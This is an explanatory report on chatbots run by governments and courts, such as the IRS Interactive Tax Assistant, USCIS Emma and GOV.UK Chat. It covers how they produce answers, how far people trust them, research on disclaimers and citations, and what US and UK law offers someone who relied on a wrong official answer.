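# Chatbots run by governments, regulators and courts: how they should handle questions whose answers carry legal force

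## What is an official assistant, and why is its error different from any other chatbot error?

An official assistant is a chatbot that a government body, regulator or court offers to the public under its own name. Tax offices, immigration services and benefits agencies use them to answer questions that people used to ask by phone or in person, such as which form to fill in or when a payment is due. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs the Interactive Tax Assistant, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) has offered Emma since 2015. The British government has GOV.UK Chat, and the Canadian government has been testing AI Answers. Many questions people ask these assistants concern rules with legal force, which can change what someone must do, may do or is owed.

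Much of the appeal of official assistants comes from staff shortages. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), a study of these tools across the US federal government, reports that IRS staff answered only 11% of the calls they received in 2021. Emma alone had responded to more than 35 million inquiries by 2020.

Suppose a woman gets a letter ending her housing benefit. She asks the chatbot on the agency's website how long she has to appeal, and reads that she has 60 days from the date of the letter. The rule gives her 30. She spends some weeks collecting payslips and files on day 45. The appeals office rejects the appeal as late, which the rule requires. She has lost the benefit and the chance to argue for it, and she has to find any legal remedy herself. The agency has lost nothing, and may never learn that its assistant gave her the wrong deadline.

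Suppose the answer had been 15 days. On day 20 she might have concluded that she was too late and never filed. With no filing to reject, there would have been no record of her loss. Blank and Osofsky describe the same asymmetry in tax, where an auditor may contact someone who wrongly claims a deduction, but typically nobody contacts someone who misses a deduction they were entitled to.

### Scripted and generative assistants

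A scripted assistant chooses from answers that officials wrote in advance. A generative assistant has a language model compose a new answer each time.

Emma and the Interactive Tax Assistant are both scripted. People ask Emma questions in their own words, and USCIS promises that they need no "government speak". The software works out the topic, returns a prepared text and opens a web page. Someone who types "Where is my visa?" gets a list of visa categories to choose from. In the Interactive Tax Assistant, which does not interpret free text, the user picks a topic (there were 55 in January 2021), answers a series of fixed questions and gets a conclusion, for instance that an expense is deductible. Zelenak, in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, points out that the tax assistant is just a decision tree, a device that existed on paper in 1963, and that Emma is close to a specialised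 search engine.

Officials told Blank and Osofsky that their tools could hardly be wrong, because staff and lawyers vet every prepared answer. "None of the content itself could ever be inaccurate," one said. On this view, the worst the software can do is match a question to the wrong answer.

A fully vetted answer can still mislead. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" The prepared answer was that travel of less than a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of more than six months also breaks the continuous residence that an applicant for citizenship needs, unless the applicant can show otherwise. That warning was on another page, several steps away. A resident who relied on Emma's answer when she went abroad to nurse a sick relative could have set back her own naturalisation.

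No official reads a generative assistant's answer before the user does. US agencies were wary of this. Zelenak, drawing on a later book by Blank and Osofsky, reported in 2025 that no federal agency was using generative AI to write customised answers for the public, and thought the chances of a risk-averse agency doing so were practically nil. Other governments were already trying it. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) offered AI Answers to visitors to federal websites from June of that year. In October the British government recorded a four-week test of GOV.UK Chat with up to 2,000 users, and in May 2026 it announced it was opening the tool to everyone with the GOV.UK app.

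### How a generative assistant produces an answer

Both tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant pages and then has a language model write an answer from them. The British government has published the most detail. *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the official record of the tool, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service, is an account by the team that builds it.

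Before anyone asks a question, filters reduce GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000 by removing material unsuitable for a chatbot and pages likely to contain personal data. Software then splits the remaining pages along their headings into roughly 700,000 short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each question then goes through six steps.

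1. The system scans the question for personal data such as email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. A language model then sorts what remains: a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that published guidance can answer.
2. The system converts the question into numbers in the same way and looks for the passages that lie closest to it. A search by meaning can find the page on tenancy deposits for someone who wrote "my landlord kept my money".
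3. A second ranking, based on the type of document, moves more current and relevant passages to the top.
4. The language model receives the question and the selected passages, with an instruction to use only GOV.UK guidance, and writes an answer.
5. Another language-model check looks at the draft's tone and quality and at whether it gives advice that it should not. Only a draft that passes reaches the user.
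6. The user sees the answer with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

AI Answers searches for relevant government pages and downloads them when a user asks a question, rather than keeping such an index, because the pages change often. In a talk on the service, the Government of Canada also described splitting the task among several smaller specialised agents and checking the output before delivering it.

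RAG leaves a language model much less room to invent things, but the wrong deadline can still get through. The search may bring up the page for a different benefit that does have a 60-day limit. The right page may be out of date. During the third Canadian trial, the employment department discovered that its own site carried old instructions for submitting forms. The model may also merge two passages or drop an exception. A final check on tone, quality and unwanted advice is not an obvious way to catch a plausible wrong number. The UK government tells users in *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) that the tool can make mistakes and that they should double-check its answers.

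An answer is grounded when the source text given to the model supports every claim in it. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if it accurately repeats an outdated page.

Accuracy is the share of assessed answers that graders rate correct, so it depends heavily on what counts as correct. The Government Digital Service checks facts against GOV.UK rather than the statute, and treats completeness as a separate criterion. In the Canadian trial of autumn 2025, 95% of answers were accurate, but only 80.5% were what the team called "golden", meaning fully correct and useful, so about one answer in seven was rated accurate but still fell short in some way.

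Abstention means declining to answer all or part of a question, with or without sending the person elsewhere. The Government Digital Service holds that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one. Some of the US officials whom Blank and Osofsky interviewed instead tracked how often their tool returned "I don't know" and tried to reduce that figure. Reducing it makes sense if the tool is failing to find answers that exist, but the target also gives a team a reason to prefer a doubtful answer to an honest "I don't know".

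### The law, guidance, an answer and a decision

In the invented case, the law is the regulation that sets the 30-day limit, and the guidance is the agency's web page explaining that regulation in plain language. The assistant's answer rewords the guidance. The decision is the letter in which the appeals office rejects the appeal. The regulation and the letter have legal force, but the web page and the assistant's answer usually don't, even though all four carry the same agency's name or come from the same government.

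The IRS explains in its *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance* that its web pages and publications do not apply the law to a particular taxpayer's facts and may leave out special rules or exceptions. If the guidance is inaccurate, "the law will control the taxpayer's tax liability", although a taxpayer who reasonably relied on it may avoid certain penalties. DSIT likewise describes GOV.UK Chat as a tool that makes no decisions and does not replace official advice. The AI Answers screen carries a notice that its answers are for information only.

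This legal position is coherent, but detail tends to drop out at each step away from the law, and most people see only the last step. Blank and Osofsky call the result "simplexity", meaning that the government presents complicated law as simple without having simplified it. A user who selects "artificial teeth" in the Interactive Tax Assistant sees an unqualified statement that the expense is deductible, but Blank and Osofsky point to conditions in the tax code that the tool leaves out.

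Someone who reads in an official chatbot's answer that she does not qualify, or that her deadline has passed, relies on that answer when she doesn't file a form. Some officials missed this when they maintained that nobody really relies on these tools, since a person who wants to take a legal position still has to file one.

### Four levels of question

How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the person was asking for. Four levels cover most cases.

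| Level | Example | What a wrong answer can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding a form or page | "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UK tax reference number) | Time, and the user will often notice |
| 2. Stating a general rule | "How can I discharge my student loan?" | A false belief, harmful once the person acts on it |
| 3. Applying a rule to facts the user gives | A car salesman asks whether he can deduct the cost of his MBA | Back tax, interest and penalties, or a lost deduction |
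| 4. Deciding a case | May this permanent resident re-enter after more than a year abroad? | The right itself |

The loan question comes from Blank and Osofsky's test of Aidan, the US student-aid assistant. Aidan listed circumstances in which a loan can end, such as school closure or total disability, but did not try to work out whether any of them applied to the user. The Interactive Tax Assistant goes a level further. In the MBA example, the salesman clicks "no" when asked whether the degree was a minimum requirement of his trade, answers a few more questions, and gets the answer that his expenses are deductible. Yet the IRS has often challenged such deductions, and courts have ruled both ways. At the fourth level, an official with discretion decides the answer. For example, a spokesman for the US border agency said that officers decided case by case how to handle residents stranded abroad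 during the pandemic.

A question that sounds general may be about the asker's own case. "Can permanent residents leave for eight months?" sounds like a request for a general rule, but the person typing it may be about to travel. The appeal question is similar, because the right deadline can depend on which decision she received and when. In *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, warned that users who enter their own facts may assume the answer takes all of them into account, when it may not. Official descriptions can encourage that assumption. DSIT, for example, advertises "quick, personalised answers" from a tool that also filters its answers for advice.

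Asking a clarifying question would help in some of these cases. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, reports from the conversation logs of a RAG system connected to all GOV.UK content that a chatbot can misread what the user needs if it answers immediately. If Emma had asked whether the resident planned to apply for citizenship, the eight-month answer would have been different. But in the second Canadian trial, some users never replied to clarifying questions, apparently because they had not scrolled down far enough to see them.

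### What sets the official case apart

Any chatbot can get a deadline wrong, but an official chatbot is run by the body that writes or enforces the rule. Zelenak expects the public to forgive a wrong tax answer from ChatGPT, because everyone knows it is a generalist, but not the same answer from the IRS. Zelenak's concern there is the agency's embarrassment. The user's position seems more serious, because the IRS can supply the answer and later charge tax, interest and a penalty to the person who followed it. People have good reason to think a tax office knows its own rules, and agencies encourage that belief. USCIS (2015) launched Emma with the promise that customers could "quickly find accurate information". According to Economic Security Project's *Direct File fact graph*, the team behind Direct File, a tax-filing tool built by the IRS, accepted that it needed a level of accuracy "commensurate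 with speaking with the authority of the IRS".

The user also often has no better source. Cauble (2026) observes in *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* that non-experts are unlikely to open the tax code and turn instead to informal guidance, which many of the 2,191 US adults in Cauble's survey confidently misread. UNC School of Law, in *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, adds that the most likely users are people who cannot afford a lawyer or a tax preparer and are the least equipped to recognise an error. Better sources do sometimes exist. Zelenak reports that in April 2025 a Google search and the free version of ChatGPT both correctly answered a common question about tax forms that the Interactive Tax Assistant did not cover. But a person with two conflicting answers will probably trust the government's, and finding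 out which is right means reading the law or paying someone who can.

An official assistant can also repeat a mistake to far more people than a clerk can. A clerk who misremembers a deadline misleads only the people who reach that clerk. The IRS built the system behind its Interactive Tax Assistant because telephone staff were giving callers inconsistent answers, and using one vetted script did make the answers more uniform. But that uniformity also spreads any mistake to everyone who takes the same path through the questions, and, as Blank and Osofsky note, each further conversation costs the agency very little. Generative assistants vary more in their answers, so an error in the generated text may reach only some users, which makes it harder to find, while an error in the source page can affect everyone who asks about it. Correcting the page doesn't help people who have already asked, and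 none of the agencies Blank and Osofsky interviewed kept a public archive where those people could look up what the tool had told them.

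## Do people treat an official assistant's answers as authoritative?

Many people treat an official assistant's answers as authoritative. Visitors to Canada's main government website were more likely to name a government assistant than Google's or Bing's as the one they trusted most, and British officials found that some users dismissed accuracy warnings because the tool belonged to GOV.UK. Whether this trust leads people to act on wrong answers is less clear, because most experiments on warnings and source links have used general-purpose chatbots and questions with nothing at stake.

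### The effect of the official name

From 4 to 17 July 2024, the Canadian Digital Service invited 3% of visitors to Canada.ca to join a study of trust in AI. The 1,513 Canadians who took part saw three chatbots' responses to "I submitted my passport application ages ago. When will I get it?" Of these, 47% trusted a Canada.ca assistant most, 20% Google's and 10% Bing's, while 23% trusted all three equally. Some said they expected the government's own tool to have the most up-to-date information.

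The 47% was a plurality, not a majority as the agency called it, because the other 53% preferred a search company's tool or had no preference. The three screenshots also differed in more than brand. Bing's listed general processing times and showed no source link at the top, while Google's gave a short summary with links. In the Canada.ca mock-up, the chatbot asked when the person had applied, the person replied "I applied on April 3", and the chatbot offered a link for checking the application's status. People who picked it may have liked the more helpful conversation rather than the brand. A better test would have shown the same answer under all three logos and included people who were not already on a government website.

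Britain's Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to try an early version of GOV.UK Chat and published the results in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Some users "underestimated or dismissed" the risk of error because of "the credibility and duty of care associated with the GOV.UK brand", though the agency did not report how many. Their confidence was misplaced, because the agency found that the answers fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK.

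Later that year the same agency gave more detail in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some believed that an answer could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, although errors can arise when a chatbot turns a page into an answer. Others thought that only a badly asked question could produce an error, or that they would spot any error themselves. That last belief is dangerous when the answer is a deadline, because someone who doesn't know the rule has no reason to suspect that "60 days" should be "30 days".

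The designers struggled to correct these beliefs. They tried a short warning on the start page, then a separate page before the chat, but neither worked well enough. They settled on a series of messages, timed so that users could read each one before the next appeared, and a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the tool could give inaccurate information. That was much higher than in earlier tests, but the team had also reworded the question it asked participants, which may explain some of the improvement.

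For the GOV.UK app, the Government Digital Service condensed the three introductory messages about the technology and its errors into one, partly to suit small screens (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). New users now see three screens. The first explains what the tool covers, the second reminds them that AI can make mistakes and that they should check the sources, and the third explains how the government uses their conversations. The agency published no new comprehension figure for this version, although brief warnings had already failed once. Users told the designers that the tool felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot.

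Some of this trust would exist without official branding. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that between 63% and 70% of survey respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on each of several topics, including public services and legal matters. But an AI label alone can reduce trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed members of a sample of 4,927 US adults identical information, presented either as AI output or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted it less when they thought AI had produced it. An official assistant carries both an official label and an AI label, and the Canadian and British studies don't separate their effects.

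### Why a tailored answer may invite more reliance than a leaflet

Readers can tell that an agency's leaflet is written for the general public. A woman reading one about housing benefit appeals has to look for the paragraph that fits her case, and she sees the exceptions and other deadlines along the way. A chatbot gives her one answer to her question, and if it leaves out an exception, she can't tell from the answer that anything is missing.

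In a 2022 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) warned that the "seemingly personalized nature" of automated answers may lead users to rely on them unduly, and it thought this made automated guidance riskier than other kinds. The Canada.ca mock-up shows that this might take very little personalisation, since the assistant asked for only one date. However, ACUS had not measured how much more people rely on a chatbot than on a leaflet.

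In early 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, asked just over 5,000 UK adults to use government web pages to deal with a rent dispute and to identify constipation in a child. A control group had only the pages, while four other groups also had a chatbot. Only about 40% of people with a chatbot used it. Overall, the chatbot groups were slower and slightly less accurate than the control group, even though BIT found no inaccurate information in the conversations. BIT suspected that the chatbot was a distraction on such a simple task. Yet people with access to it found the task easier and expressed more trust in AI generally (63% against 56%). BIT suggested that the government setting may have made the chatbot more credible, but it did not test this with a group using the same chatbot on a private website.

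Small design choices can make a reply seem more personal. In February 2026 the Government of Canada advised departments not to give their assistants human names or use words that suggest a person is answering live, such as "now" or "chat", which appears in the British tool's name.

### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that telling people errors are possible had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and improved error-checking in three kinds of task. An official assistant could warn, for instance, that it often misses rules for people who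 receive two benefits at once. Blanchard and colleagues also caution that studies of real organisations' assistants are rare, and that few researchers have studied how a branded interface affects users' judgement.

One exception is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared three interventions on difficult questions and found that a disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked best. It improved people's judgement about when to follow the AI on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, without slowing them down significantly. But a reader who doubts an answer to an LSAT question can check it by reasoning through the question again, which isn't possible with an appeal deadline.

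People's own reports of a disclaimer's influence are poor evidence of whether it affected them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate a disclaimer's influence on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.26 when the disclaimer appeared in a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

An assistant could instead show a confidence level with each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots carried a signal of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. That difference is tiny, given that the wrong drug answer recommended a starting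 dose five times too high. The experiment measured opinions, and nobody had to act on an answer. In separate interviews, one person took "very confident" to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have had unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, and that a more structured display led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches. Li and Aral found that colour-coding passages by the model's certainty lowered trust, even when the colours marked some passages as highly certain.

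*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that makes everyone a little more doubtful could therefore help the woman who read "60 days" but lead someone else to ignore a correct deadline.

### How many people open the links

In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, and 39 people said they never did.

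Records of what people do suggest that they rarely open the sources cited in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 12,593 Google searches that produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Many of those searches must have been trivial, so the figure probably understates how often people would check an answer about their tax. But click rates were also low in a study where checking was part of the task. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, and the click rate for the most-clicked assistant was about 12%. Twelve students are too few for a general estimate.

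The most informative experiment is by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it supplied three links, which were real and mostly accurate. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

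| Theta's response contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong. The bottom row is closest to what an official assistant provides, and even there more than three-quarters of participants accepted the wrong answer. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the differences between rows matter more than the level of error.

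Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, most participants who opened a link still got the answer wrong, but they did better than those who had links and ignored them (37.0% correct, compared with 24.2%). Reading the source seems to have helped, though people who click may also be more careful.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. Li and Aral found that reference links raised trust in AI answers just as much when the links were broken or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that randomly chosen citations also raised trust, and that trust was lower when people checked them. These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' table, because a link can make people more confident and still help a few of them avoid a mistake. How much a link helps will depend partly on where it leads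 and how easy the relevant passage is to find.

In tests of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service saw users follow links when they wanted more depth or reassurance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its account of two later pilots with more than 10,000 users, reports that people appreciated being able to check answers at the source, but does not report how many did so. The share of users who checked, broken down by how much was at stake in the question, would be more useful to other governments than another laboratory study.

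### Is the trust reasonable?

The case for trusting an official assistant is that the agency knows its own rules and that governments encourage the trust. In ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, two members of the GOV.UK Chat team say that "users can trust the answer comes from government". The launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), described the tool as "firmly rooted in the principles of clarity, accuracy and trust". Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, argue that people who consult a public service rely on the institution to stand behind its facts and sources. They were writing about an Icelandic service that answers questions on the European Union, and their argument seems stronger for an agency that can also stop someone's benefits.

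However, the user of a tool like GOV.UK Chat has seen a warning and has links to the guidance. The woman in the housing case had a lot to lose, and if the linked page states the 30-day limit plainly, she could have checked it in a minute and saved her appeal.

That argument holds for simple facts on a correct page but weakens quickly beyond that. Someone who checks an answer against an outdated page will find that they match. The permanent resident who asked Emma about eight months abroad would have needed to know that citizenship had a separate rule before she could look for it. The warning is also the same for every answer, so it doesn't show users which ones to doubt. At the 90% accuracy the Government Digital Service reported in March 2026, a user who checks every answer will find nothing wrong about nine times in ten, and will lose much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

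It is reasonable for users to start by trusting an official assistant, but careless to act on a deadline it gives them without opening a link that states the deadline. They are not careless if they miss an error that only someone who already knew the law could find. The agency, however, knows from its own research that some users will discount the warning, so it cannot be surprised when they rely on the answers, whatever effect the disclaimer has on their legal claims. ACUS recommends that agencies decide whether good-faith reliance on the tool protects a user from a penalty, and announce the decision prominently. Users would then know who bears the consequences of a mistake, which they cannot learn from a notice that AI can make mistakes.

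## What does the law do for someone who relied on a wrong official answer?

The law usually does little for someone who relied on a wrong official answer. In the United States, Britain and Canada, such an answer rarely changes the tax a person owes or the benefit they can claim, though it may help them avoid a penalty. France protects people who follow certain published guidance, but that protection probably does not cover a chatbot's own wording. Courts and legislatures developed most of these rules for letters, leaflets and phone calls, so how they apply to a chatbot is partly guesswork.

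### The graduate and her MBA

Blank and Osofsky describe a recent graduate who has just started work at a large company and wants to know whether she can deduct the cost of an MBA. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble 2025) describes what happens when she uses the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant. One question is whether the expenses relate to a job "already established" when the course begins. She is already in the job, so she clicks "yes". After a few more questions, she gets the answer that the expenses are deductible.

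Her "yes" may have been wrong, because whether someone's trade is "already established" is a tricky legal question. The more basic problem is that the same answer says further down that employees can no longer deduct education expenses, because of a 2017 tax law. She is an employee, so that sentence means the answer above it does not apply to her.

Suppose she deducts $20,000 of tuition and pays tax at 22%. Her tax bill falls by $4,400. If the IRS audits her, she will owe the $4,400 plus interest, and possibly a penalty, commonly 20% of the unpaid tax, or $880. Showing the auditor the tool's answer will not save the deduction, because the IRS cannot grant a deduction that the statute denies. At most, it may spare her the $880 penalty. If she would not have taken the degree without the deduction, she has also spent $20,000 because of a wrong answer, and tax law does not compensate her for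 that.

A wrong answer can be harder to fix when it leads someone to pay too much tax rather than too little. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a student asks the tool whether her college swimming scholarship counts as income. She has to stay eligible to compete and may have to attend promotional events, so she says that all of the money was payment for required services. The tool tells her to include it in her income, which may be wrong. If she finds out after the deadline for amending her return, having relied on the tool will not get her more time. In 1984, a federal court in Illinois refused to extend the time for a taxpayer after an IRS agent made an incorrect statement. Penalty relief would not help her either, because she paid too much.

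Many people expect better treatment than this. In Cauble's survey, 56% of respondents in one scenario and 52% in another thought a taxpayer in the swimmer's position would get extra time. Between 41% and 48% thought someone in the graduate's position would avoid a penalty, an outcome that is at least possible.

### Why estoppel rarely binds the US government

Estoppel is a legal rule that stops someone from going back on what they said when another person has reasonably relied on it and would be worse off as a result. People can use it against companies and private individuals, but US courts have almost never let them use it against the federal government.

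The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). An agent of a government insurer told a wheat farmer that his whole crop qualified for insurance. But part of it was spring wheat sown on land already planted with winter wheat, which the regulations excluded. When drought destroyed most of that part, the insurer refused to pay. The Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but held that the government was not "just another private litigant". Anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. The regulations were published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so they bound the farmer whether or not he knew about them.

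Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He wrote that people who deal with the government have to "turn square corners", but he saw no reason why the government shouldn't have to do the same. His objection seems even stronger for an official chatbot, which people use because they don't read sources like the Federal Register.

In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a non-profit that provided home health care. The non-profit had asked Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments, whether it could claim the salaries of staff whom another federal programme was already paying for. Travelers wrongly said yes, more than once. Over three years the non-profit received $71,480 too much, relied on the money to expand, and then had to repay it.

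The court explained that when an official's mistake prevents the government from enforcing a law, everyone else loses something. But it did not rule out estoppel in some future case where citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" might outweigh the public interest. The non-profit lost because it had only to give back money it should never have had, and because it knew that Travelers only passed policy questions along. The advice was also oral, and the court thought written advice deserves more confidence because its author has to reflect on it and other people can review it.

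The court considered written advice more reliable because of the human thought behind it. That reasoning applies to a scripted assistant's answers, which staff vet in advance. A generative assistant also gives the user a written record, but without that human thought.

The closest precedent for a chatbot that repeats an outdated page is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Before taking on overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist told him he would lose it only if he exceeded the limit two years running, and gave him an official form with the same rule. The form had been right in 1981, but Congress had since cut the period to one year. Richmond earned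 $19,936, which was over the limit, and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

He lost in court as well. Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a statute authorises it, and the statute denied him the pension for those six months. The majority argued that if officials' mistakes could oblige the government to pay, officials who disliked a law could get round it by giving people wrong advice. The majority also predicted that agencies facing such claims would give less advice, which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

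That last argument is a prediction about how agencies would behave, and the court cited no data to support it. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but called the constitutional argument "a red herring". Congress had already set aside money for the pension scheme, he wrote, and the dispute was about how to run it. Justice Thurgood Marshall would have let Richmond win. The decision still ruled out estoppel for claims to federal money that a statute does not allow. By then the court had reversed every lower-court finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

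The woman who missed her housing benefit appeal would have a somewhat better argument than Richmond, at least if a federal agency ran the scheme, but her case still wouldn't be strong. Richmond wanted money that the statute denied him, whereas she may have been entitled to her benefit and lost it only because of the deadline. In *Heckler*, the court accepted that losing something you were entitled to is a real loss. US courts can also extend some deadlines for fairness under a separate doctrine, equitable tolling, but not where the legislature meant the deadline to be absolute.

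Suing the federal government for damages doesn't solve the problem. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over many kinds of wrongdoing by federal employees, but it excludes claims for misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate.

Congress sometimes writes exceptions. Under a 1989 law, someone who fails to apply for certain Social Security payments because an agency employee misinformed them is treated as having applied on the day they were misinformed or the day they became eligible, whichever is later. Someone who was given a wrong deadline needs something close to this. But the law covers misinformation from an "officer or employee", and Congress passed it long before chatbots could answer such questions.

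### Can a chat transcript cancel a US tax penalty?

Penalties are different, because tax law itself allows the IRS to drop them. The strongest protection is section 6404(f) of the *Internal Revenue Code*, the federal tax statute. It requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by one of its officers or employees, if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing, gave adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the advice. The IRS (1990) issued regulations under which a written reply counts as advice only if it applies the law to the facts the taxpayer submitted and reaches a conclusion.

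A chat transcript meets some of these conditions. If the graduate typed "I'm an employee at a large company, can I deduct my MBA?" and got a plain "yes", she would have a written question, a written answer and a conclusion about her own facts. But an officer or employee must have given the advice. With a scripted assistant, she could argue that IRS staff wrote the answer and the software only delivered it. That argument is much weaker with a generative assistant, because no employee chose the words.

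The Interactive Tax Assistant has a notice that reads, in part, "This does not constitute written advice in response to a specific written request". Cauble explains in *Disclaimers* that this cryptic wording is meant to tell users that the automatic relief in section 6404(f) does not apply. A user who doesn't know the section would hardly guess that. The notice states the agency's view, and a court could in principle decide that a particular exchange met the statute's conditions anyway. But a "specific written request" is hard to find when the user only clicks on fixed options.

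The other way to avoid a penalty is to show "reasonable cause" and "good faith". Zelenak, drawing on Blank and Osofsky's book, says that taxpayers can't rely on wrong informal guidance even to avoid penalties, but Cauble says that relying on it is one of several facts that may help. Cauble's account seems better, because the IRS's own manual allows penalty relief for wrong oral advice, and in 2021 the agency said that relying on its published FAQs could count as reasonable cause. It would be odd if a wrong answer could help a taxpayer if it came over the phone but not if it appeared on a screen. Still, the graduate would have to persuade someone to grant relief, because it isn't automatic.

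Much depends on who she is and what else she could have read. The US Tax Court rejected this defence from a lawyer who said he had relied on the instructions for a tax form, because someone with his training should have sought professional advice. When someone seeks relief after relying on wrong oral advice, the IRS also considers whether it gave the correct information elsewhere. Cauble points out that this could count against people without advisers, who may look only at informal guidance. If a chatbot links to the correct page, a careful user can avoid the mistake, but the IRS has a reason to refuse relief to someone who didn't open the link. The graduate is in a worse position, because the answer itself included the correct rule.

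Interest is harder to cancel than a penalty. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Limitations of Interest Abatement Claims Under I.R.C. § 6404(e)(1)* describes taxpayers who told a court that an IRS agent had assured them by phone they would owe no interest. The statute allows the IRS to cancel interest caused by an unreasonable error or delay in a "ministerial or managerial act", roughly the handling of a case. The regulations exclude decisions about how tax law applies, so a wrong answer about a deduction doesn't qualify.

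### Legitimate expectation in the United Kingdom

British law is more generous in principle. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can hold a public body to a promise or statement if going back on it would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. In *MFK Underwriting*, a 1989 tax case, the High Court required the statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". A taxpayer who wants to rely on a ruling must also have put all his cards "face upwards on the table", so that the tax authority knew what it was ruling on.

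HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, takes a similar position. According to the consumer organisation Which?, HMRC accepts that its wrong advice may bind it only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on the advice and enforcing the law would be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would be worse off financially.

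GOV.UK Chat's answers can sound like clear and unqualified statements. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes tests by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for better tax treatment of people on low incomes. The group asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back their winter heating payment. The answer began with a definite "No", although the rule depends on total income, not just the pension. The chatbot then suggested checking the income threshold, which a court would probably read as a qualification. In another test, the chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, without explaining that the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value. Taken alone, that answer comes close to a clear and unqualified statement, and it could lead to a large tax bill.

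But users must accept DSIT's terms and conditions, which include the sentence "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." HMRC would argue that this sentence and the links under each answer qualify everything the chatbot produces, and it would probably win. The user's best reply is that courts consider how a reasonable person would understand a statement, and that the government advertised the tool as accurate. That reply is stronger if the user checked the linked page and it was also wrong, because the user then had no way of finding the error.

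The terms also make it difficult to disclose all the relevant facts, because users have to agree not to enter personal data. Which? reports that they can enter some details, such as a salary, but a capital gains question may depend on who lived in the house, when, and how the owner acquired it.

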